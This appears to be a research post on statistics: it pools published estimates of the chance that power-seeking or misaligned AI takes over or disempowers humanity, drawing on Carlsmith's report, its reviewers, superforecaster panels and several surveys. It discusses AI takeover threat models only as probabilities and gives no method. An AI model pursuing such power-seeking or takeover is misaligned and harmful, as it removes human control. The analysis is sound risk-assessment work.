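Some people also refuse because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts sent people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Two of the 12 who used it mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. This small, informal poll suggests that such reasons could account for about 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts considers that unlikely. If a tenth of the 2022 non-respondents were sceptics below the threshold and the rest resembled the respondents, the 48% would fall to 44%. Twelve volunteers are too few to support the 10% figure, but the true share would have to be several times higher to change the result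 much.

AI Impacts also defends its response rate as normal for a large survey, and points to a comparable survey of AI researchers with a 4% response rate. That is a fair reply to the charge of carelessness, but a normal response rate leaves the limits just as far apart. More usefully, AI Impacts suggests that future work pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect. If the payment went to a random group and raised its response rate to 50%, the limits for that group would still be 50 points apart, but the organisers could see whether people who answer only for a large payment give lower probabilities than people who answer for $50.

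## Pooling the reviewers of Carlsmith's six-step argument

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave public estimates of the risk it describes. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 16.8%, the median is 2.75% and the log-odds pool is 1.3%, all recomputed from the individual answers. The two highest estimates account for 70% of the mean, and leaving out the two lowest would make the log-odds pool almost six times higher. A separate panel of superforecasters settled on 1%.

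### The six premises and Carlsmith's own estimate

Carlsmith estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe as a result. He considers systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

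| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith's probability (published) | Running product (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
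| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and treats it as a lower bound, because AI systems could take power even if some of the premises are false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and the total would still include outcomes other than extinction.

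Carlsmith was unsure of his estimate. When he used low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The report still gives the original six probabilities, so readers can't tell from it which premises he changed his mind about.

### Twelve reviewers and who controls each pool

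Carlsmith collected the reviews in a post, *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Open Philanthropy told reviewers that short answers were fine, according to the instructions reproduced in Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). Ten of the twelve reviews came from the first round, and Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format, so the pools exclude it.

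Two reviewers gave limits instead of single figures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, answered "more than 77%", and an anonymous computer scientist answered "less than 0.001%". The next table uses 77% and 0.001% as their answers. Its last three columns show each pooled estimate recomputed from the individual answers without the person in that row.

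| Reviewer | Overall probability (published) | Mean without them | Median without them | Log-odds pool without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | More than 77% | 11.3% | 2% | 0.77% |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 12.4% | 2% | 0.82% |
| Lifland | 30% | 15.6% | 2% | 0.93% |
| Levinstein | 12% | 17.2% | 2% | 1.03% |
| Nanda | 9% | 17.5% | 2% | 1.06% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 18.0% | 2% | 1.16% |
| Wallace | 2% | 18.1% | 3.5% | 1.23% |
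| Anonymous 1 | 2% | 18.1% | 3.5% | 1.23% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 18.3% | 3.5% | 1.39% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 18.3% | 3.5% | 1.42% |
| Anonymous 2 | Less than 0.001% | 18.3% | 3.5% | 2.42% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 18.3% | 3.5% | 3.42% |
| Nobody removed | | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.28% |

Soares's estimate affects the mean most. Without it the mean drops by a third, and without Daniel Kokotajlo's as well it is 5.9%. The log-odds pool depends most on the philosopher David Thorstad. Removing his estimate nearly triples the pooled estimate, and removing Anonymous 2's as well raises it to 7.4%. With only twelve people, dropping a different pair from each average can reverse which one is higher.

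No single reviewer controls the median, but removing any one of them changes it to either 2% or 3.5%, the two middle answers. In the first round, before Lifland and Levinstein submitted their reviews, the mean was 15.9%, the median 2% and the log-odds pool 0.71%. Their answers, both fairly high, raised the log-odds pool by 80% but the mean by less than a percentage point.

Adding Carlsmith as a thirteenth person makes less difference. With his original estimate of 5%, the log-odds pool is 1.4% and the mean is 15.9%. With 10%, the lower bound he gave in 2022, they are 1.5% and 16.3%. The median is 3.5% in both cases.

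The reviewers with the highest and lowest estimates disagree about several things. Kokotajlo expects APS systems early, with a median date of 2030, and thinks they would very probably disempower humanity once they began doing large-scale damage. Soares expects civilization to respond so incompetently that even a moderately difficult technical problem would defeat it. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel expect APS systems later. Aschenbrenner also gives only even odds that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because he thinks the systems' values would probably be only slightly wrong and might be better than human ones.

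Thorstad's answer is so low because he gives 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth, which multiply to one in 200,000. If he had given 5% to each and kept his other answers, his overall probability would have been 0.011% and the group's log-odds pool would have been 2.1% instead of 1.3%. The mean would have stayed at 16.8%.

Readers argued about his figure in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* One found it laughable and recommended calibration training. Another replied that extreme probabilities are fine in principle, because anyone who considers millions of possibilities must give most of them a tiny probability, but agreed that some of the table's numbers were ridiculous. The same reader wondered whether people should hesitate more over very low probabilities in a chain than over very high ones. There is a good arithmetical reason to do so,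 since a premise at 0.1% caps the product at 0.1% whatever the other answers are, while a premise at 99.9% barely changes it.

### The two one-sided answers

The reviewers' other answers suggest how far their true estimates lie beyond the limits they gave. Soares used a shorter chain of premises than Carlsmith. He gave 85% to the first premise, 95% to a version of the third and 95% to catastrophe given those, which multiply to 76.7%. His overall answer is probably this product, stated as a minimum. If he thinks such a catastrophe requires APS systems, his true figure can't exceed the 85% chance he gave that they would be feasible by 2070.

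Anonymous 2's estimate is harder to interpret. This reviewer put the probability of disempowerment far below 1%, and the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe far below 0.1%. Multiplying those limits gives 0.001%, so the intended overall estimate is probably much lower. But a note in the public table suggests that the reviewer may have misread the last premise. Someone who put disempowerment below 1% but thought it would almost certainly be catastrophic could have an overall probability of 0.1% or more.

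The next table recomputes the log-odds pool of all twelve reviewers for several combinations.

| Value for Anonymous 2 | Soares at 77% | Soares at 85% | Soares at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, if the last premise was misread | 1.86% | 1.95% | 2.46% |
| 0.001%, the stated limit | 1.28% | 1.33% | 1.69% |
| One in a million | 1.06% | 1.10% | 1.40% |
| One in a billion | 0.60% | 0.62% | 0.79% |

Anonymous 2's estimate accounts for most of the variation in the log-odds pool. Raising Soares's estimate from 77% to 85%, the most his own figures seem to allow, barely changes the pool. The mean is more sensitive to Soares. It rises from 16.8% to 17.5% with his estimate at 85% and to 18.6% at 99%, while no plausible value for Anonymous 2 changes it noticeably. The median is 2.75% in every case. Dropping both reviewers gives a log-odds pool of 1.5% and a mean of 12.4%.

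### The Good Judgment superforecasters

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and answer further questions about artificial general intelligence. The 21 reviewers, ten of them listed as AI experts, first worked alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge each other, and other superforecasters joined. The published 1% is the median of everyone's latest forecast in May 2023, so it comes from a larger group than the original 21.

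| Premise | Carlsmith (published) | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 (published) | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.52% |
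| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.21% |

The superforecasters nearly agree with Carlsmith on the first four premises together. They put the chance of power-seeking AI doing $1 trillion of damage by 2070 at about 10%, and he puts it at about 14%. Their main disagreement is whether people could contain AI systems that had already done that much damage. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that failures on that scale would grow into permanent disempowerment, and the superforecasters give 5%.

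Pooling premise by premise can give a different answer, in this case 0.21% instead of 1%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates warns that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities are as uncertain as these. The remaining calculations pool only people's overall probabilities.

Most of the answers the 21 reviewers gave on their own were lower than 1%. Eighteen gave a usable number, with a median of 0.25% (0.3% as published) and a mean of 2.6%. One of the 18 answered zero. Replacing that zero with the lowest nonzero answer, 0.000002%, gives a log-odds pool of 0.09%. The other three reviewers answered "less than 1%", "well below .5%" and "20% or around 0%". Counting the last answer as 20% would raise the mean from 2.6% to 3.5%, and counting it as zero would lower the mean to 2.5%.

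After the discussion, the panel's median overall probability rose from 0.3% in the first round to 1% in May 2023, even though its medians fell for two of the premises, disempowerment (from 13.5% to 5%) and catastrophe (from 76.5% to 40%). New people had joined between the rounds, so this doesn't prove that anybody was inconsistent, but it suggests caution about treating the premise medians as the reasoning behind the 1%.

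### Pooling people or pooling panels

Panel size depends on invitations and budgets, so the earlier argument for giving each group equal weight applies here too. The next table shows the results recomputed from individual answers, using the 18 superforecasters' first-round numbers.

| Rule | 12 reviewers | 18 superforecasters | All 30 people equally | Two panels equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16.8% | 2.6% | 8.3% | 9.7% |
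| Median | 2.75% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.65% |
| Log-odds pool | 1.28% | 0.09% | 0.26% | 0.34% |

Weighting the panels equally raises every estimate by between a sixth and a third, because the smaller and more worried panel gets half the weight instead of two-fifths. By contrast, switching from the log-odds pool to the mean multiplies the estimate by about 30.

Using the published median of 1% for each of the 21 superforecasters instead gives an approximate log-odds pool of 1.09% with people weighted equally and 1.13% with panels weighted equally. The weighting makes little difference because the separate pools for the two panels are now close, at 1.28% for the reviewers and 1% for the superforecasters. The mean still depends on the weighting, at 6.7% with people weighted equally and 8.9% with panels weighted equally. Both means are probably too low because replacing every superforecaster's answer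 with the median removes the highest answers.

The superforecasters' 1% is far below the reviewers' mean of 16.8% but close to the reviewers' log-odds pool, so whether the two groups disagree depends on which figures are compared. A fairer comparison uses answers that members of both panels gave alone. On those answers, the superforecasters are lower under every pooling rule, by a factor of 6 for the mean, 11 for the median and 14 for the log-odds pool.

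### AGI by 2070 and catastrophe by 2200

The superforecasters' additional questions dispensed with the six premises. The panel's medians in May 2023 were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity would go extinct, or have its future potential drastically curtailed, because of loss of control of AGI. Multiplying the two medians gives

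0.40 × 0.06 = 2.4%

as an approximate probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and such a catastrophe follows by 2200. This is more than twice the 1% they gave for catastrophe by 2070, but it allows another 130 years. The two figures fit together if the panel expects more than half of the danger to come after 2070.

The 40% is harder to reconcile with their 80% for APS systems by the same date. APS systems need to beat the best humans at only some important tasks, so they could well arrive before AGI. Carlsmith accepts that the two answers are technically compatible but questions whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

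According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in the XPT gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, a third of the Good Judgment figure. The XPT's demanding definition of AGI may explain part of the difference. Multiplying 13% by the Good Judgment panel's 6% would give 0.8% instead of 2.4%. Superforecasters' estimates therefore vary a good deal with the panel and the definition, even before anyone chooses a pooling rule.

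### Why Carlsmith changed his view only a little

Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly after seeing the superforecasters' answers. The arguments he had read in their reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to numbers without persuasive arguments, especially on long-run questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

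The last reason is sound, since only the surprising part of a disagreement is new evidence, but Carlsmith accepts that it can't justify ignoring the panel altogether. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers should make him less worried, at least slightly. If he began at 10% and gave the panel's 1% a fifth of the weight in a log-odds average, he would end at 6.4%. With equal weights, he would end at 3.2%.

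Carlsmith is especially reluctant to defer on the sixth premise, which he regards as largely a matter of ethics rather than forecasting. That is reasonable, because a good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't help much in judging whether a future run by AI systems would be bad. But the sixth premise explains little of the gap between his estimate and the panel's. Replacing the panel's 40% with his 95% raises the product of their medians from 0.21% to 0.50%, which is still a tenth of his own estimate.

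How much weight superforecasters deserve also depends on how hard they thought about the subject. Carlsmith said they had engaged with the arguments in some depth, citing both the XPT and his own reviewers. An XPT participant replied that there had been barely any debate, at least in that person's subgroup.

### Whether a chain of premises makes estimates too low

Soares and Lifland object that Carlsmith's framing lowers everyone's estimates, because small doubts about each premise compound over a long chain. Someone who won't go above 80% for any claim about the future can reach an overall probability of at most 0.8⁶, or 26%, with six premises, compared with 51% with three. Soares thinks the argument should instead treat survival as the outcome that requires many things to go right. If the same person gave 80% to each of six conditions for survival, they would put survival at 26% and catastrophe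 at 74%.

Lifland compares the problem to a strategy board game, where good players think about positions from which they expect to win, not just avoiding the next loss. For AI, such a position would be one in which no actor is ever likely to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He argues that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular system will take power, and so to underestimate how many actors would all have to be careful. If the safe position is hard to reach, very high probabilities may be right for some premises even though they feel overconfident.

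Carlsmith replied that a focus on reaching a good future would bring in too much, including human misuse of AI, mediocre outcomes and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that the chance of reaching a state where nobody deploys such systems matters. Lifland answered that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them. His own chain gives 30%, and he predicted 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, including those outside the six premises.

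Grossi (2025) makes a related point in *What are the odds?* about a different model, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which treats the ways humanity might survive AI as layers of protection. He argues that, because of how the layers are related, a person with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give disaster a higher probability than first appears. He also doubts that linear models of this sort can capture the uncertainty.

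Carlsmith had anticipated part of the objection. He warned that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true and so treat the premises as less connected than they are, and that extra premises may lower the final estimate. He also noted that a short chain can hide how many things must happen. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter, because he had already settled on 5% and tried to keep his versions consistent.

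The reviewers' answers provide a better check, because reviewers could give an overall probability that differed from the product of their premise probabilities. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall and listed the problem with long chains among his objections. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their product differed from the estimate they would have given without the chain. Two reported overall probabilities far above their products, 5% against 0.007% and 15% against 0.4%. Another gave 5% against 2.8%, and one gave a lower overall probability, 12% against 16%.

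Thirteen of the 18 superforecasters with usable numbers, however, gave an overall estimate almost exactly equal to the product of their step probabilities. They may have checked the product against their intuition and agreed with it, or they may just have multiplied. If they just multiplied, their overall estimates can't show whether the chain of steps biased them.

Such a bias would affect the log-odds pool proportionally more than the mean. If the framing had halved every reviewer's odds, correcting for it would roughly double the log-odds pool of the original twelve, from 1.3% to 2.5%, but would raise their mean by only about a third, from 16.8% to 22.2%. The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, which can't rise much further.

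## Combining estimates across studies

Pooling the medians of six studies of AI catastrophe gives an estimate between 6% and 11%, depending on the formula and weights. Including only studies that asked about extinction itself gives 1% or less, so the choice of event affects the result more than the formula or weights do.

### What each study asked

Four more sources join the XPT, the surveys of AI researchers and the two panels that reviewed Carlsmith's argument.

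Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with strong records, mostly on public forecasting sites. Eleven of them estimated the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming that no earlier catastrophe prevented such AI from being built (Samotsvety, 2022). They dropped the highest and lowest answers and averaged the log-odds of the rest, which gave 25%. All eleven answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

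In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The question did not mention AI, so these figures cover every cause.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, the running estimate of human extinction from any cause before 2100 has stood at 0.3%, so the part due to AI should be no larger. Another set of questions on the site implied a 12.16% chance, in the plain community figure, that the population would fall by more than 95% by 2100. When the same forecasts were combined with more weight on forecasters with better records, the figure was 3.66%.

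The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the newest figures, from May and June 2026. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which had 277 experts in an earlier round (LEAP's *Wave 2*, 2025), estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 2% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. To combine these into one figure, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is.

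| Study | Event | End date | Year asked | People | Published aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | Extinction through AI, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 2022 | 163 | Medians of 0.38% (superforecasters) and 3% (AI experts) |
| AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment through AI | None, or 100 years | 2024 | 1,489 | Median 10% |
| Carlsmith's reviewers | Existential catastrophe through power-seeking AI | 2070 | 2021–2023 | 12 | Individual answers only |
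| Good Judgment | Existential catastrophe through power-seeking AI | 2070 | 2022–2023 | 21, later more | Median 1% |
| Samotsvety | Takeover by misaligned AI | 2100 | 2022 | 11 | Trimmed log-odds pool 25% |
| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 2026 | 59 | Median 25% |
| Metaculus | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | Running | Varies | 0.3% |
| LEAP experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2026 | 277 in an earlier round | Medians of 2% (slow progress) and 10% (rapid) |

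### Adjusting for end dates

Both of Carlsmith's panels forecast to 2070, while most of the other studies run to 2100. The simplest adjustment assumes a constant annual risk, as Grilo's conversion did. A risk of R₁ over T₁ years then becomes, over T₂ years,

R₂ = 1 − (1 − R₁)^(T₂/T₁)

From the start of 2022 there are 49 years to the end of 2070 and 79 to the end of 2100. The reviewers' recomputed median of 2.75% becomes

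1 − (1 − 0.0275)^(79/49) = 1 − 0.956 = 4.4%

Converting each reviewer's answer separately raises their arithmetic mean from 16.8% to 21.8% and their log-odds pool from 1.3% to 2.3%. Conversion raises the Good Judgment superforecasters' figure from 1% to 1.6%, counting from the start of 2023.

Several groups gave forecasts for two dates, so the assumption can be tested. The third column of the next table applies a constant annual risk to the earlier forecast. The rows that assume artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 come from the survey after the XPT and cover extinction from any cause.

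| Forecasters and event | Earlier date (published) | Later date at constant risk (calculated) | Later date (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, extinction | 0.03% by 2050 | 0.08% by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, extinction | 1.1% by 2050 | 3.0% by 2100 | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% by 2100 | 2.3% by 2200 | 3% |
| XPT AI experts, assuming AGI by 2070 | 6% by 2100 | 13% by 2200 | 7% |
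| LEAP experts, mass death, slow progress | 1% by 2050 | 3.0% by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, mass death, rapid progress | 5% by 2050 | 14% by 2100 | 10% |

A constant risk fits the forecasts of the XPT's AI experts almost exactly between 2050 and 2100 but fits the other rows less well. The superforecasters expected the risk to grow, so the formula gives less than a quarter of their actual forecast. The experts who assumed AGI by 2070 expected nearly all the risk to come by 2100, so the formula gives almost twice their actual forecast. Their forecasts make sense if the dangerous period is the first few decades of very powerful AI and a world that survives it is fairly safe.

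Questions without a deadline cause a worse problem. Any constant annual risk above zero adds up to certainty over unlimited time. An answer of 5% to a question with no end date is therefore incompatible with the assumption of constant annual risk, and no choice of T₁ can convert it. The researchers' 10% stays unadjusted below, although it may include some risk after 2100.

### Equal weight for each study or for each person

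The grid uses one figure for each of the six studies with a known number of participants: 1.0% for the XPT, 10% for the AI researchers, 4.4% for Carlsmith's reviewers, 1.6% for Good Judgment, and 25% each for Samotsvety and the summit. The XPT figure approximates the median of all nonzero answers, based on Grilo's annual figure. The extinction-only columns use the XPT and Metaculus when each study has equal weight, and only the XPT when each participant has equal weight. Every entry is an approximation based on summaries.

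| Rule | Six studies, equal weight | Six studies, headcount | Extinction only, equal weight | Extinction only, headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11.2% | 9.6% | 0.65% | 1.0% |
| Median | 7.2% | 10% | 0.65% | 1.0% |
| Log-odds pool | 6.3% | 8.3% | 0.55% | 1.0% |

Pooling one number per study makes the rules seem to agree, as it did with the XPT's group medians. Applying the same rule within each study and then across studies gives a wider range. The next table shows the results for five studies, leaving out Samotsvety. For Good Judgment's superforecasters, it uses the 18 usable answers they gave on their own. The means and medians for the AI researchers and the summit are published figures, and the other entries are recomputed or approximated.

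| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | 4.1% to 8.4% | 1.0% | 0.43% |
| AI researchers | 18.2% | 10% | 6.2% |
| Carlsmith's reviewers | 21.8% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| Good Judgment, first round | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Summit attendees | 34.1% | 25% | 27% |
| Pool, equal weight per study | about 17% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Pool, weighted by headcount | about 17.5% | 10% | 4.9% |

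With equal weights, the mean is now more than eight times the log-odds pool, compared with less than twice in the grid.

Weighting the six studies by headcount gives the survey of AI researchers 85% of the weight and the XPT 9%. The imbalance is greater if an analyst pools only the XPT (169 people, median 1%) and the larger 2023 survey (2,778 people, median 5%). The survey then gets 94% of the weight, and the log-odds pool is 4.6%, compared with 2.3% under equal weights. If the XPT's median had been 0.1%, the pooled estimate would have fallen to 4.0% with headcount weights and 0.7% with equal weights.

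Headcount is also a poor measure of how much thought went into an answer. The 2023 questionnaire took about 15 minutes, so its respondents spent roughly 700 hours on it in total. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration spent about 1,200 hours on AI risk, if the median time in each camp was typical. The grid omits this collaboration, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, because its organisers recruited people for their disagreement.

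Giving each study equal weight has the opposite weakness, because a small or unrepresentative study counts as much as a large one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, with the median in the 40–60% band. The researchers adapted their question from the 2023 survey and warn that the audience was self-selected. Including this audience as a seventh equally weighted study, with an estimate of 50%, would raise the arithmetic mean from 11.2% to 16.7% and the log-odds pool from 6.3% to 9.0%.

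A compromise is to weight each study by its effective number of people, using the earlier formula for shared errors. If errors within every study have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,489 researchers count as about 10 independent people, the XPT's 163 as 9.5 and Samotsvety's 11 as 5.5. The six-study mean is then 10.8% and the log-odds pool 6.0%, both close to the equal-weight results. If errors are at least this correlated, equal weight per study is the better of the two simple options.

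### From a broad catastrophe to extinction

Five of the six studies in the grid asked about events that people could survive. To convert such an answer, an analyst needs the identity

P(extinction) = P(broad catastrophe) × q

where q is the probability that humans die out if the broad catastrophe happens. The broad answer does not contain q, so someone has to supply the missing judgment.

In their comments, the summit's respondents differed on how likely extinction is and what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another thought extinction would be quite likely if humanity gave up control. A third would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

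The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates q at about 25%, as the chance that AI causes literal extinction within 300 years if it takes over. The value for 2100 should be lower, because extinction could come after that year. The next table scales the estimates from the five broad studies by several values of q, leaves the XPT at 1.0% and weights all six studies equally. The results are approximate.

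| Assumed q | Arithmetic mean | Median | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.88% |
| 25% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| 100% | 11.2% | 7.2% | 6.3% |

Raising q from 10% to 50% multiplies the pooled estimate by about four, while switching between the mean and the log-odds pool always changes it by less than a factor of two. Using one q for every study is also crude, because the studies cover different events. The eleven Samotsvety forecasters also gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070, and that catastrophe could be a disaster other than a misaligned takeover.

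For the LEAP figures, q is instead the chance that an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill nearly everyone. XPT participants forecast both events. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 18% of their median for mass death, and the AI experts' was 25% of their own. If the experts' ratio still held in 2026, the LEAP panel's 2% and 10% would correspond to extinction risks of about 0.5% and 2.5%. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to q, but this is the only conversion based on the same people's forecasts of both events.

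Some studies use the word "catastrophe" for events so much smaller than extinction that no sensible q exists, so their estimates don't belong in a pool with extinction forecasts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts for whom a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy counted as catastrophic. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that level by 2030. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion.

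### How far the studies are independent

Several of the studies share people or reading material. Eli Lifland, a founder of Samotsvety who wrote up its forecasts, was also one of the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report. Most of the Samotsvety group had read that report, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. A few of the group are superforecasters. The XPT and the Good Judgment panel also drew on superforecasters, so some people may have answered in both.

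The XPT's briefing material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. People tend to stay near a number they have just seen, and a reader of the tournament's report suspected that this explained why the AI experts ended up at 3%. One participant, who had answered 22%, thought many others were unwilling to go above the estimates of about 5% and 10% from Carlsmith and Ord because they saw them as the highest a reasonable person could give. Nobody has tested either explanation. If the list influenced answers, a pool that includes both the XPT and the earlier estimates partly counts those estimates twice.

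The summit may have had a similar problem. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a set of ideas, circulated memos by central figures and then polled the readers. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. That would weaken the complaint about the memos but not the one about invitations.

The earlier formula for people who share errors also applies to studies. If the errors of any two studies have correlation r, then n studies count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Six studies with a correlation of 0.5 count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7. A hundred would count as only 1.98, because the number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

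Correlation between the studies greatly increases the uncertainty around the pooled estimate. The six log-odds in the grid have a standard deviation of 1.49. If the studies were independent, the standard error of their average would be 1.49/√6, or 0.61, and one standard error either side of the 6.3% log-odds pool would run from 3.5% to 11%. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of studies falls to 1.7. The spread between the studies also understates the true error, because a mistake that all six share does not make them differ. Dividing the variance by 1 − r corrects for this. With both adjustments, the range runs from 1.3% to 25%, about as wide as the range of the studies.

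The value of 0.5 for r is an assumption. Six studies of different events are too few to measure r, and an error the studies share can't be detected from their estimates.

### Earlier attempts at one figure

Lifland published a ranking of the sources he would defer to. His top choice was individuals with good judgment who had spent a great deal of time on AI risk, such as Carlsmith. Samotsvety came second, superforecasters third, and AI experts with good judgment but less time on the subject fourth. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers because he thought most respondents did not see such forecasting as their job. He also gave little weight to Metaculus because he guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading Carlsmith's report.

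That ranking gives almost no weight to the study that dominates a headcount pool. Dropping the researchers from the grid lowers the headcount log-odds pool from 8.3% to 2.7%, but the equal-weight pool only from 6.3% to 5.7%. Lifland admitted to bias in ranking his own group above superforecasters. He also published a figure of 14%, instead of 25%, for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. Using that figure in the grid would lower the equal-weight log-odds pool to 5.6%.

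*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven well-known people, ranging from below 0.01% to 99.9%, beside the 2023 survey's mean of 14.4%, but does not pool them. Pooling the listed figures, using the midpoint of each range and the stated limit of each one-sided answer, gives an arithmetic mean of 41%, a log-odds pool of 36% and a median of 20%. The log-odds pool is unusually high because the list has an extreme answer at each end. Choosing different people would change the results, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* acknowledges that those listed do not all mean the same thing by "doom". It also calls the 14.4% an extinction risk, although the survey question included disempowerment.

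People may also tone down estimates published under their own names. In 2021, 44 people working on long-term AI risk answered a survey that was published without their names. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of a drastically worse future because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended. That was higher than about three-quarters of some 15 estimates already in print, many by people at the same organisations. The questions differed, so caution in public is only one possible explanation for the gap.

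Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers when the field cannot agree on anything. A reader of his article replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since either is worth cutting by orders of magnitude. If so, the disagreement over pooling matters less than it appears to, at least until estimates fall well below 1%. Another reader pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. If they do, a low pooled figure is not an argument against restrictions, because it already assumes them.

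### Whether answers from 2022 still count

The XPT closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and Samotsvety's figures are from September 2022. Pooling these estimates with those from 2026 treats people who had seen very different AI systems as if they had the same evidence.

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that views on timing have changed much more than views on the eventual risk. According to Portfolio, the year by which researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey. Over the same period, the mean answer to the general extinction question rose only from 15.7% to 18.3%. That question has no deadline, so earlier arrival doesn't necessarily raise the answer. Forecasts for a fixed date, such as 2100, should be more sensitive to timing, because earlier arrival moves some of the danger to before that date.

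An analyst can update the XPT's forecasts without a new survey. Suppose a reader in 2026 gives AGI by 2070 an 80% chance and ignores any extinction risk without it. The median extinction risks given AGI, 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts, then become 0.8% and 4.8%. Pooling these in log-odds with equal weight for each group gives 2.0%, compared with 0.67% for the same respondents' original forecasts. This method replaces the respondents' views on timing but keeps their views on what AGI would do, which may also have changed.

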